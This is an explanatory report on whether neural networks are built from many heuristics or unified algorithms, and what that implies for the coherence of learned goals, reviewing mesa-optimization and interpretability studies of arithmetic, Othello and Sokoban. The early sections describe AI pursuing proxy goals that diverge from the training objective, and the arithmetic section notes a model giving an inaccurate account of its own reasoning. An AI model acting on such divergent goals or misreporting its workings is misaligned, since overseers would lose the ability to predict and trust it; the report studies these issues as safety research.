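# Heuristic competence in neural networks and the coherence of learned goals

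## What is meant by a heuristic, a goal and coherence

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its parameters, which a training procedure gradually adjusts until the program does well at some task. Nobody writes the method the network ends up using, so researchers have to examine its internal workings to learn how it gets its answers. In several cases they have found many partial rules instead of the single procedure one might expect. Some people who work on AI safety think that if training builds a network's abilities from many small rules, it may build the network's goals the same way.

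In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) traced how the language model Llama3-8B completes "226 - 68 =". They found many neurons (small computing units inside the network) that each raise the score of the right answer a little. One does so because it responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180. Suppose a company puts a network built like this in charge of its purchasing. The network might have one aim, such as keeping costs down, that governs everything it does. Or it might have one tendency to favour low prices when an invoice is in view, another to favour whatever the last manager asked for, and nothing that ranks the two. These two cases would be hard to tell apart in an ordinary week, but the network's behaviour could differ greatly between them in an unusual one, and someone who knew only that it was good at purchasing could not say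 which behaviour to expect.

### Heuristics and algorithms

A heuristic is a simple rule that responds to a limited pattern of inputs and is often, but not always, right. In arithmetic, the rule favours certain answers, and in an agent it favours certain actions. *Value Formation*, an essay on how agents might come to have values, defines a heuristic as a function that takes in some part of the world, as the agent has inferred it, and outputs a recommended action. Such a rule is much narrower than a goal, as a rule for braking at red lights is much narrower than a goal of arriving safely. The step from skills to goals is tempting in large part because heuristics for answers and heuristics for actions have the same form.

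A bag of heuristics is a mechanism in which many heuristics each shift the output a little, and the shifts add up to the answer. A unified algorithm is one procedure with a short description that covers every case of a task. For example, the instructions for the column subtraction that children learn at school fit on an index card and work for numbers of any length. A network can also memorize, which means it stores the answer to each question. Nikankin and colleagues place the bag of heuristics between memorization and a true algorithm.

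A bag of heuristics and an algorithm can be hard to tell apart in practice. A big enough bag can match any algorithm on a finite set of questions, and a short algorithm can use heuristics for some of its steps. A chess program, for example, may search ahead systematically but score the positions it reaches by rules of thumb. So the claim that a network "is just heuristics" means little without a level of description.

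### Objectives in training and objectives in the network

A network's "goal" can mean either what training rewarded or what the network itself works towards. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) introduced separate terms for the two in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. The base objective is the loss or reward that training optimises. Training searches through possible parameter settings for those that score well on this objective. Sometimes the resulting network also searches, looking through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented inside it. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" is their opposite of "meta") and its internal objective the mesa-objective. Programmers choose the base objective, but the mesa-objective is whatever internal standard happened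 to produce good scores during training, so the two can differ.

Their example is an agent that learns to navigate mazes and earns a reward for reaching a door. Every door in training is red, so the agent earns the same reward whether its objective is "reach a door" or "reach something red". In mazes with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, an agent with the second objective will competently find its way to the red objects instead of the doors. But an agent could also reach red objects, at least in simple mazes, by following a few rules like "if there is red on the left, turn left", with no search and no stored objective.

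Hubinger and colleagues define optimizers by their internal structure rather than their behaviour, because a system can produce a result without searching for ways to achieve it. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle because a designer searched for a shape that would, but the cap itself does no searching. An observer could still infer an objective from what the cap does, which Hubinger and colleagues call a behavioural objective. For a bottle cap, this would be "behave like a bottle cap", which is accurate but not useful.

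In this report, a "learned goal" is an outcome that a trained system steers towards across varied circumstances, whether or not the system explicitly represents it. The term falls between "mesa-objective", which has strict requirements, and "behavioural objective", which has very weak ones. A contextual goal is a learned goal whose influence on behaviour varies with features of the situation.

A network can be good at a task without being a mesa-optimizer because training can do the work of finding good actions in advance, by tuning rules until they give those actions directly. Alternatively, the network can do this work while running, by comparing options for the case in front of it. In tic-tac-toe, simple rules already give perfect play, so search can't improve on them. Plants likewise survive on responses that evolution selected beforehand. Hubinger and colleagues judged that for many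 models of 2019, where developers spent vastly more computation on training than on running, most of the work would happen in training and leave "a network of highly-tuned heuristics". They expected this approach to stop working where situations vary so much that rules prepared in advance rarely fit. Chess was one of their examples, and Jenner, Kapur and colleagues later reported, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, a chess network that represents future moves internally.

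Hubinger and colleagues assume that search gives a system enough structure for its objectives to be coherent. In a footnote, they call this assumption reasonable but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for coherence.

### Three senses of coherence

Coherence is, broadly, the degree to which a system's choices fit one stable set of trade-offs. People use the word for at least three properties, and can easily measure one but report a result about another.

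One sense of coherence is structural, meaning that the system contains a single represented objective and uses it to select what it does. A mesa-optimizer with one mesa-objective is coherent in this sense by definition. Observing behaviour cannot establish this kind of coherence without strong assumptions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) proves that no one can uniquely split a policy (a complete rule for what to do in each situation) into a planning method and a reward that the planning serves, and argues that a preference for simple explanations does not solve the problem. For example, a chess player who loses every game may be trying to win and playing badly or trying to lose and playing well, and the moves would be the same in both cases.

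Coherence can also mean making consistent trade-offs across contexts. If a system gives up ten minutes to save a dollar in one setting, it should accept about the same exchange in another setting that differs in no relevant way. When all of a system's preferences fit together like this, they can be described by a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) notes that some sets of preferences match no utility function. The standard example is a system that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, since A's number would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's, which is impossible. Researchers can measure this kind of coherence from behaviour. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), for instance, proposes a measure that depends on how much a given utility function helps to predict what a system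 does.

If outcomes are described finely enough, any behaviour fits some utility function, even a bottle cap's. Applying the phrase "differs in no relevant way", and so testing for consistent trade-offs, therefore requires a prior judgement about which differences should not matter.

*The Narrative Continuity Test* (2025) uses the term "goal persistence" for keeping the same aim over time. A system with goal persistence sustains its objectives through the disturbances of a conversation until it completes them, revises them or they expire. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a test by Chiappetta and Mahari that scores stable purpose, commitment over time and internally consistent reasoning on separate scales. This seems right, because a system can have some of these properties without the others.

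A phone's route planner has a represented objective, the shortest travel time to a destination, and searches for routes that score well on it. The objective does not persist, because the planner drops the destination when the user types in another. If the planner has too little time to search, its choices may stop fitting any steady trade-off between, for example, distance and traffic, even though the stored objective has not changed.

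A delivery robot might choose its actions from a table that engineers filled in beforehand, using one fixed exchange rate between minutes and battery charge. Its choices would fit a single set of trade-offs about as well as possible, although its decision system contains only the table. A person, by contrast, can spend six years working to finish a degree while valuing an hour of study quite differently from day to day, depending on how the choice is presented.

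According to *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026), language models become more coherent as they grow and as developers train for coherence directly, but the personas they adopt still drift over long conversations and long stretches of autonomous work. A model could state the same preferences in a thousand new conversations and still stop pursuing a goal three hours into one of them.

How much these distinctions matter depends on the purpose. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) explicitly treats the appearance of consistent goals as sufficient, since part of its purpose is to identify which systems people would recognise as persisting individuals. That appearance is a much weaker guide to what a network will do in untested circumstances.

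### Probes, ablations and activation patching

If a network's behaviour doesn't settle the question about its internals, the obvious next step is to study them directly. This is called mechanistic interpretability, and much of it consists of finding circuits. A circuit is the subset of a network's components that accounts for most of its performance on a given task.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property off a network's activations, the numbers its components produce on a given input. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain the information. Failure is only weak evidence that they don't, because a different probe might have succeeded, as *Representation in large language models* (2025) points out. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the technique, notes that researchers have nonetheless often taken a low score as a sign of absence. Success also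 doesn't show that the network uses the information, a limit that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. For example, a probe might find the exit's location in a maze agent's activations even if the agent isn't heading for the exit.

Ablation gives more direct evidence of whether a network uses a component. Researchers switch off the component by setting its activity to zero or to its average, then see what the network can no longer do. A large loss suggests that the component was necessary. A small loss is harder to interpret, because networks sometimes contain backups that take over when the main component fails. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) mentions a case in which the backup compensated for about 70 per cent of the lost effect. If researchers ablate one component at a time,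 a dormant backup can look irrelevant. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proposes removing the main components first and then checking which others have become more important.

Activation patching replaces a component's activity with its activity on another input. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a researcher runs a model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" while overwriting one component with its saved value. If the output shifts from Rome towards Paris, that component carries information about which landmark the prompt names. Because the two prompts share their language and grammar, the swap does not disturb information about them, whereas an ablation would disturb everything the component carries.

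Copying activity from a run that shows a behaviour into one that lacks it tests whether the component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying the other way tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. Disrupting one component has no effect if another can produce the behaviour alone, and restoring one is not enough if the behaviour needs both. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) therefore criticises calling a successfully patched component "the" mechanism when other components might serve equally well. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves, for an idealised model, that every component in a set can flip a decision when patched even though none does when ablated.

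A bag of overlapping heuristics is likely to look much like this, and a set of overlapping goals presumably would too. Removing one rule and seeing no change would be weak evidence that the rule was unused. Heimersheim and Nanda also warn that patching results hold only for the kinds of prompt used in the experiment, which is a problem for studying goals because the question there is mostly about unfamiliar situations.

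### The two rival claims

The first claim is that networks built from many heuristics will tend to have many goals. Training strengthens whatever led to reward in a given situation, so it should produce many influences on choice, each tied to the kind of situation that formed it. The best-known version of this claim is shard theory, which calls these influences shards. On this view, the network in charge of purchasing has several contextual goals, and what it does in a new situation depends on which of them the situation activates and how strongly. It may be very capable without having a single objective. Any coherence comes from how the shards interact, and it may be local or temporary.

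The second claim is that pressure towards generality merges separate goals into fewer, more general ones, as it does with skills. Its defenders can accept that a network starts out as a bag of heuristics. They expect general procedures to replace these heuristics as the network meets more varied problems, because one general procedure is more compact than a thousand special rules and works in cases the rules don't cover. They expect goals to merge too, as conflicts between them become more damaging. The strongest form of the claim, which *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) attributes to some AI alignment researchers, is that capability and coherence are inherently tied, so any sufficiently capable AI will behave approximately as if it were maximising one utility function. On this view, the piecemeal structure of present networks is a stage of development and is weak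 evidence about what more capable networks will pursue.

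## How language models do arithmetic internally

Arithmetic is a convenient test of whether a network uses many rules or one procedure. The methods taught in school are short and well known, so researchers know which intermediate values a single algorithm would have to compute, such as the carried 1 in 36 + 59. Several groups have now studied the internals of the same few models, and they describe their findings in quite different terms.

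All the models in this section are transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words, parts of words or numbers) and processes the token at each position through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which copy information between positions, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), a block of neurons that processes the information at each position separately. After the last layer, the network gives every possible next token a score, and a higher score means a higher probability.

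### A vote among many rules

Nikankin and colleagues examined Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, none of which had received special training in arithmetic. Each prompt consisted of two whole numbers up to 300, one of the four basic operators and an equals sign. The researchers kept only prompts whose answer was a single token.

They found the circuit by activation patching between prompts such as "21 + 17 =" and "226 − 68 =", looking for swaps that moved probability from 158 towards 38. In Llama3-8B, very few attention heads mattered. Three of them copied the first number, the operator and the second number to the last position, where MLPs in the second half of the network produced the answer. The researchers then set everything outside the circuit to its average activity and calculated the circuit's faithfulness:

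faithfulness = (circuit − nothing) / (whole model − nothing)

Each term is the right answer's score divided by the highest score, and "nothing" is the model with every component set to its average. The result averaged 0.96 over the four operators. The test used only questions that the model answers correctly, so it shows where the model's correct answers come from but doesn't cover its mistakes.

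A circuit could still contain either an algorithm or a bag of heuristics, so the researchers went down to single neurons. An MLP's output is a sum with one term per neuron:

output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …

Here aₙ is the activity of neuron n on the current prompt, and vₙ is a fixed vector that raises the scores of some tokens and lowers others. Each neuron can therefore be treated as a rule. The rule's condition is whatever makes the neuron active, and its output is the set of answers whose scores vₙ raises. Keeping about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 per cent, was enough for high faithfulness.

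The researchers plotted the activity of these neurons and saw recognisable patterns. Some neurons respond when a number or the result lies in a certain range, others when it leaves a certain remainder on division or has a certain digit in a certain place. One type responds when the two numbers are equal and, in subtraction, promotes the answer 0. Neurons that respond to only one of the two numbers often pass information to later neurons instead of promoting an answer directly.

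A program then matched neurons to these types. It counted a match when at least 60 per cent of the prompts that a rule covers were also among the prompts where the neuron was strongest. By this standard, the program classified 91 per cent of the 3,200 top neurons for each operator as heuristics. That figure needs some caution because the researchers drew up the categories after looking at the neurons, and a neuron that meets the 60 per cent threshold may be doing something else that overlaps with the rule. Nikankin and colleagues say that they may have imposed human concepts on the network.

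The ablations are better evidence. Switching off all the neurons of one heuristic type lowered accuracy on the questions that heuristic covers by an average of 29 percentage points, from a baseline of 95 per cent. Accuracy on other questions fell less. In a second test, the researchers removed the neurons whose rules applied to a particular question. Accuracy fell much further than when they removed the same number of neurons whose rules did not apply.

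The models keep working without a whole type of rule partly because the neurons often fail to respond to questions they should cover, so removing them changes little, and partly because several unrelated rules support each answer. The table illustrates this with a toy version of 226 − 68. Its first rule copies a real neuron in Llama3-8B, but the other three rules and all the scores are invented.

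| Rule | Adds to 148 | Adds to 158 | Adds to 168 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The result is between 150 and 180 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| The result is between 130 and 160 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| The result has a 5 in the tens place | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The result ends in 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 3 | 6 | 3 |

The right answer, 158, wins by three points, although three of the four rules support a wrong answer just as strongly. Without the second rule, the totals are 1, 4 and 3, so 158 still wins, but by one point. Without the third rule as well, 158 and 168 tie. The last rule doesn't separate these three candidates, but it counts against 157 and 159.

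Real errors seem to come from narrow margins too. Nikankin and colleagues found that when Llama3-8B got a question wrong, the neurons that applied to it together gave the right answer slightly less support than when it got a question right. A shortage of applicable rules did not explain the errors, since the questions it got wrong had more applicable neurons on average.

The researchers also checked whether the heuristics had replaced an earlier method. They examined saved copies of Pythia-6.9B from every 10,000 steps of training between step 23,000 and step 143,000. The final set of heuristics built up gradually. At each checkpoint, an average of 79 per cent of the heuristics' contribution came from neurons that would still act as heuristics at the end of training. Removing 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every checkpoint, which suggests that the model was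 not relying on a different method earlier in training.

This is mild evidence against the view that general procedures replace heuristics during training, since nothing replaced the bag of heuristics. However, step 23,000 was the first checkpoint with good arithmetic, so the study can't show what happened before then. Pythia-6.9B was also a weak test case. It answered 43 per cent of the questions correctly overall, but only 4 per cent of the subtractions.

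All four models represent a number like 226 as one token, whereas school methods work digit by digit. Nikankin and colleagues point out that a model with separate tokens for 2, 2 and 6 might do arithmetic differently.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, and concluded that these models do use an algorithm. They started with how the models represent numbers. They found that a model's activity on a number a is close to a weighted combination of nine quantities, which are a itself and, for each period T = 2, 5, 10 and 100, the pair

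cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T)

The first quantity grows steadily with the number. Each pair gives the number's position on a circle, and the positions repeat every T numbers, so 7, 17 and 27 have the same position on the circle with period 10. A line and a circle together make a helix, like the path of a spiral staircase.

Patching the helix into GPT-J in place of the real activity tests whether the model uses it. At the best layer, this raised the score of the right answer by 7.2, compared with 8.3 for the real activity and 3.1 for a polynomial with the same number of terms. The helix therefore keeps most of the information the model needs for addition.

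The proposed method is the "Clock" algorithm, which earlier researchers had found in small networks trained only to add numbers and take remainders. To add 6 to 8 on a clock face, you turn the hand six hours forward from eight o'clock. The algorithm does this on every circle at once. In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 copy the helices for the two numbers to the last position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum, and the MLPs in layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into scores for possible answers.

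The combining step could rest on a school identity, since

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

gives a position for the sum from the positions of its parts. But Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate this calculation in the network. They say that the Clock may be one method among several, and the helix for the sum had a weaker effect in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models. The missing step is a serious gap, because it is the step on which the two accounts differ most. A helix for the sum could come from one multiplication rule applied throughout, or from many neurons that each supply a piece of it.

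The accounts are otherwise quite compatible. In the first, a neuron that responds to numbers ending in 2 or 7 is a heuristic about remainders after division by 5, and in the second it detects a position on the circle with period 5. Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled the inputs to the most important 1 per cent of GPT-J's neurons as mixtures of such repeating patterns, and the modelled inputs gave about 75 per cent of the performance of the real ones. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use repeating features of this kind but consider them only part of a more complex mechanism.

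The helix also works less well outside addition. On integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and solving x − a = 0, it preserved less of the useful information than a generic statistical summary of the same size. These models may therefore have one algorithm for addition without having a single algorithm for arithmetic.

### Two pathways to one answer

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model made by their employer, Anthropic, adds 36 and 59. They trained a more readable substitute for the model's MLPs. The substitute's units, called features, often correspond to recognisable concepts. They then mapped which features influence which, and tested the maps by suppressing or swapping features in the real model.

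The model adds 36 and 59 using two pathways. One estimates the sum. Features for adding something near 57 lead to a feature for adding a number near 36 to one near 60, and then to "the sum is near 92". The other pathway finds the last digit. Features for a number ending in 9 lead to a feature that works like an entry in an addition table, "something ending in 6 plus something ending in 9", and then to "the sum ends in 5". Together the two pathways give 95.

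Lindsey and colleagues call these pathways heuristics, and neither could answer the question alone, but the combination is more reliable than that word suggests. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so choosing the one nearest the rough estimate gives the right answer whenever the estimate is off by less than five. Here it is off by three. This procedure is short to describe and works for every sum where the estimate is close enough. A parallel algorithm can look like a collection of loose rules to someone who examines one pathway at a time.

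The addition-table feature for 6 and 9 was also active in texts with no visible sum. In a table of astronomical observations, one observation began at minute 6, earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, and the model had to predict the end time, minute 45. Another text cited volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so the volume's publication year is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, because 9 plus 9 ends in 8.

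The model can also use the feature for an intermediate step in a longer calculation. In "(4 + 5) * 3", the features for 4 + 5 promote the answer 9 by default, but features that respond to the form of the expression lead the model to multiply the 9 by 3 and answer 27.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, but the map for its answer showed the two pathways. Lindsey and colleagues explain that the model learns to explain by imitating explanations in its training data, while a separate process shapes how it adds. A model's description of its own goals could be wrong for the same reason.

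These findings come from chosen examples. The method gave the researchers satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present their cases as proof that certain mechanisms exist, but do not claim to show how common those mechanisms are.

### One mechanism for sums, months, weekdays and hours

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) provides the most thorough evidence of reuse. The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B plain additions and questions about three repeating cycles: months ("what month is six months after August?"), weekdays ("what day is three days after Friday?") and hours (what time it will be four hours after 13:00). Within one cycle, the model correctly answered 82 per cent of the month questions, 92 per cent of the weekday questions and 97 per cent of the hour questions.

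To find the month six months after August, the model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 into February. Earlier work had shown that it represents the months in a circle, so it might plausibly have moved six places round from August instead.

The researchers looked for where the addition takes place by finding the part of the model's activity that carried a given quantity, such as the starting month, and swapping it between prompts. Swapping either the starting month or the number of months just before the MLP in layer 18 changed the answer as predicted more than 95 per cent of the time. Just after the MLP, the success rate for the starting month was about 80 percentage points lower, and a part of the activity now carried the result. Weekdays, hours and plain sums gave similar results at the same layer.

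If the model uses the same addition for all four tasks, the result from one should work in another. To test this, the researchers copied the relevant activity from "6 + 8 =" into an unrelated question about months and expected the answer February. Copying from plain addition succeeded at least 40 per cent of the time on each of the three cyclic tasks. On months, it succeeded about as often as the model answers such questions correctly without intervention.

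Activity was also copied in the other direction, from month prompts to addition prompts. For example, activity from "six months after August" made the model answer an addition prompt with 14. These transfers gave the predicted sum in over 60 per cent of cases, counting erroneous answers that were 100 too high, such as 114. The transferred activity never made the model answer with a month. It also distinguished sums of 3 and 15, although both correspond to March, so at this point the model has a sum that it has not yet converted to a month.

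For month questions that the model got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", the transfer still produced the correct total (30 in this example) in 63 per cent of cases. In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the total into a month.

Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a plain-language account from the company behind the study, works through 6 + 8 on each circle:

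- With period 2, the positions are 0 and 0, and the sum is 0.
- With period 5, the positions are 1 and 3, and the sum is 4.
- With period 10, the positions are 6 and 8, and the sum is 14, which becomes 4.

These three results fit 4, 14, 24 and so on, and the larger circles pick out 14. The small circles are still useful because neighbouring numbers lie very close together on the large ones. Two neurons in layer 18 track whether the sum is odd or even. When the researchers switched off just those two, the model shifted probability from the right answer to its neighbours.

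Feucht and colleagues identified 28 neurons that do most of this computation, about 0.2 per cent of the layer's MLP. The neurons form groups by period, and the contributions within each group add up to a vector that points to the right place on the circle. Switching off all 28 cut accuracy on plain addition from 95 to 24 per cent, while switching off all the other neurons in that MLP instead left it at 86 per cent. The cyclic tasks use subsets of the same neurons, with 16 for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours, except that one hours neuron is outside the 28.

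Many of these neurons look like heuristics when examined one at a time. One responds to odd sums, and another to hours and months whose number ends in 6. None of them adds by itself, but together they perform one function with a short description, "add the two inputs", and the model uses it for tasks that look quite different. So finding that a skill consists of many small parts does not show how many functions those parts perform. Likewise, many small influences on a system's choices could add up to a single goal.

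The example supports only part of the case for consolidation. Goodfire explains the reuse by the limited number of parameters available in training, which rewards a network for sharing them between related tasks. This explanation is plausible but untested in this study. The four tasks are also unusually easy to combine because they all require the same operation and don't interfere with each other, whereas goals can conflict. Even within arithmetic, sharing has limits, since Nikankin and colleagues found that about 45 per cent of the important neurons for each operator were unique to it.

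The conversion from 14 to February may be less general than the addition. Most errors within one cycle came when the answer had to wrap round to the start, as with two months after December. The model also could not do explicit remainder arithmetic with 7, 12 or 24, which suggests that it has no general procedure for wrapping round and learned the step separately for months, weekdays and hours. Feucht and colleagues did not study this conversion. They also caution that their results cover only one model, and that steering its answers through the circles required signals ten times their natural size, so the circles may not be the whole mechanism.

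### Carries and written working

The studies so far concern answers that a model gives immediately, but for longer sums, models often write out their steps first. In the school method, these steps include carrying from one column to the next. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, looked for carries both in the activity of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct and in the text it writes. The model's developers released copies from successive stages of its later training. The first had learned to imitate example answers, the second had also learned from preferences between answers, and the final one had gone through reinforcement learning with rewards for answers that a program can check.

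The model's results don't look much like those of column addition. Accuracy was close to perfect on two-digit sums, but even the final copy got only 73 per cent of six-digit sums right. All three copies did best on problems where a carry runs through every column, as in 9999 + 1, and worst on problems whose digits misleadingly suggest a long chain of carries. Writing the last digit first should be easy for a model that uses column addition, which produces the digits in that order, but the final copy's accuracy was 57 per cent in that format and 86 per cent in the normal one. However, the two tests used different sums.

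Even so, probes could read the carries from the model's activity, about equally well in the first and final copies. To test whether the model used this information, Dalton took pairs of sums with opposite carries into a chosen column and tried to swap the carry. The sums were designed so that a successful swap would change only the digit in that column. A learned swap of part of the activity produced the complete predicted answer in 1 of 64 cases for the first copy and 8 of 64 for the final one. Direct activation patching succeeded in none of 64, and pushing the activity along the directions found by the probes also failed.

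These failures could mean that the model spreads its carries over many components, or encodes them in a form that the interventions could not handle. They could also mean that the model adds by a method in which a carry is just a by-product of knowing the digits. Dalton could not tell whether one of these explanations was correct or the interventions were in the wrong places.

The clearest difference between the copies was in their written working. Dalton gave the steps that each copy had written for 77 problems to all three copies to finish. Answers were more accurate when the final copy had written the steps, but it mattered little which copy finished the problem. Writing out steps also raised the final copy's accuracy from 86.9 to 93.1 per cent on problems that it completed both with and without them. These results fit the idea that reinforcement learning makes written steps more useful,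 but they do not establish it, because the copies differ in training data as well as training method, and the final copy's gain from writing steps was not significantly larger than the first copy's.

The swap also does not show how a copy uses working it did not write. The copy might calculate from it, check its own answer against it, or pick out the answer. To see whether carries in the text matter, Dalton blocked the final copy's access to particular statements while it continued its working. Blocking the line that applied a carry disrupted the answer no more than blocking a random line did. Also blocking the previous line, where the model had worked out the carry, disrupted the answer more than blocking two random lines did. The model seems able to recover a carry from nearby text when one mention is missing.

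This leaves open where an algorithm for addition would be, if the model has one. It could be in the network's activity, as in the Clock account. But the column method could also exist mainly in the text, with the model writing "carry 1", reading it back and going on to the next column. Each small sum could then come from many heuristics combined or from a shared set of adding neurons. If it came from heuristics, the model would still be following a unified algorithm in its text, and examining only its neurons would miss that algorithm. The blocking experiment offers some support for this, but blocking also changed digits in other columns and affected whether the model finished its answer, so the missing carry may not be the only cause of the disruption.

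## Local rules and planning in game-playing networks and language models

Addition takes the same few steps every time, but a game player keeps facing new positions, and a mistake may not show until many moves later. Hubinger and colleagues expected rules prepared in advance to stop working in tasks like this, so games are a natural place to look for networks that search instead. Search is relevant to goals because a system that compares options needs a standard for comparing them.

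### Othello-GPT and its many rules

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal if it traps a straight or diagonal line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. Othello-GPT is a transformer with 8 layers and 25 million parameters, trained on lists of random legal moves to predict which moves are legal next. It never receives a picture of the board, but probes can read from its activations whether each square is blank, the current player's or the opponent's. Editing those activations to change the state of a square changes the model's predictions to fit the edited board.

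The model therefore works out the board and uses it. In 2024, a group of researchers published interim findings on how it does this, and their best guess was that it uses a bag of heuristics. When a player moves on A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, one rule pushes the model's estimate of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". The rule also responds, wrongly, when B4 or C4 is "mine", and the model doesn't correct those squares until a later layer. The researchers often saw the estimate for a square rise and fall from layer to layer, as one would expect if the model were adding up many unreliable rules.

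The model then has to turn the board into a list of legal moves. There are 1,036 patterns of discs that make a move legal, counting each location separately. The researchers looked for neurons that are active when one of a small group of patterns is present and inactive otherwise. They gave each neuron an F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect match and falls when the neuron misses a pattern or responds without one. In layers 4 to 6, single neurons matched 75.2 per cent of the patterns with an F1 above 0.99.

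Switching off one of these neurons in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of the move it supports by an average of 1.5 per cent and left other moves almost unchanged. The change is in the expected direction, but it is small, so the model clearly doesn't depend much on any one of these neurons. The pattern neurons in the last layer have the opposite effect. Switching one off raised the probability of its move by an average of 15 per cent, perhaps because the model has to spread its probability evenly over all the legal moves and these neurons keep the obvious ones from getting too much.

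Some other neurons respond mainly to how many moves the players have made, which helps the model predict legal moves because corners are almost never legal early in a game. The model's top prediction is illegal about 0.01 per cent of the time, an error that a short program containing the rules of Othello would never make. These errors are good evidence that the model isn't running such a program exactly, although the researchers could not rule out that it has a succinct algorithm alongside its heuristics.

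### How a parallel algorithm can look like a bag of rules

One reply to these findings was that an algorithm would look much the same from the inside if a network ran all its steps at once. Column addition passes a carry along one column at a time, which a network with a fixed number of layers can't do for very long numbers. A constant-depth adder, a standard example in the theory of circuits, works out every carry simultaneously. Take two binary numbers a and b, and count positions from the right, starting at 0. A carry enters position i if some earlier position j has a 1 in both numbers and every position between j and i has a 1 in at least one of them:

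cᵢ = 1 if, for some j < i, aⱼ = bⱼ = 1 and, for every k between j and i, aₖ = 1 or bₖ = 1

For position 3, this gives three separate checks:

- both numbers have a 1 in position 2
- both have a 1 in position 1, and at least one has a 1 in position 2
- both have a 1 in position 0, and at least one has a 1 in each of positions 1 and 2

Adding two 64-digit binary numbers this way takes 2,080 such checks. A one-line formula generates all of them, although each is a narrow rule about its own stretch of digits.

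The meaning of "algorithm" is also less clear for a circuit than for a program. A circuit accepts inputs of only one length, so a designer needs a different circuit for each length and could store every answer in each. Complexity theorists exclude this by requiring a single program to generate the whole family of circuits, which they then call uniform. The reply suggested a similar test for Othello-GPT. If a short description generates its rules, the model has an algorithm and runs it in parallel.

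The 1,036 patterns pass this test easily. "Start at any square, go in any of the eight directions over one or more opposing discs, and stop at one of your own" generates all of them. But the patterns come from the rules of Othello, and the test concerns the rules in the network. Those fit the description only roughly, since a quarter of the patterns had no closely matching neuron in the layers examined, and the description doesn't cover the neurons that track the number of moves. The researchers could not apply the test to the rules for working out the board, because they had a few worked examples and no full list.

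Othello-GPT's architecture may also have left it few alternatives to heuristics. The obvious way to follow a game is to update the board after each move, which can take 60 updates in a row, and the model has only 8 layers. It also cannot reuse a finished board from an earlier move, because it completes that board in a late layer and would need it in an early one. A bag of heuristics may be close to the best method that such a network can run. If so, its heuristics reflect the network's architecture more than what training tends to produce, and a network that can repeat its steps might learn a different method.

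### A planner made of local parts

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box stands on a target. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) examines a network that learned the game from rewards, without being given a planning method. The network received 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for putting a box on a target, and lost 1 for taking a box off a target and 0.1 for every step. It has three main layers, runs them three times before each move, and carries its internal state over to the next move.

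This state consists of 96 channels, each a grid of numbers laid out like the level. Taufeeque and colleagues identified 59 of them as path channels, which store future moves. A high number on a square in a "box right" channel means the agent will push a box to the right from that square. Some channels store moves up to about 10 steps ahead, and others 10 to 50 steps ahead. The network needs both because two boxes may have to cross the same square in different directions. It keeps the later push in a long-term channel until the earlier one is over.

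The network builds a plan using kernels, small grids of weights that it applies identically at every square. Suppose a box must go along a corridor and round a corner to reach its target. One set of kernels responds to the picture of the level by producing some activity beside the box and beside the target. Extension kernels then extend this activity into two paths, one square at a time, forwards from the box and backwards from the target, until the paths join. The kernels for going straight are stronger than those for turning, so a path usually turns only where something blocks it.

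Walls put negative numbers in the path channels. The extension kernels spread these back along the path just as they spread positive ones, which weakens a path that leads to a dead end until another can replace it. When the researchers made the numbers at the wall positive in a level with a dead end, the network planned a route through the wall. They made the same change in cases from 512 levels where a plan had suddenly weakened next to a negative number. This prevented the weakening in 85 per cent of cases in long-term channels and 49 per cent in short-term ones, where negative numbers also have other uses.

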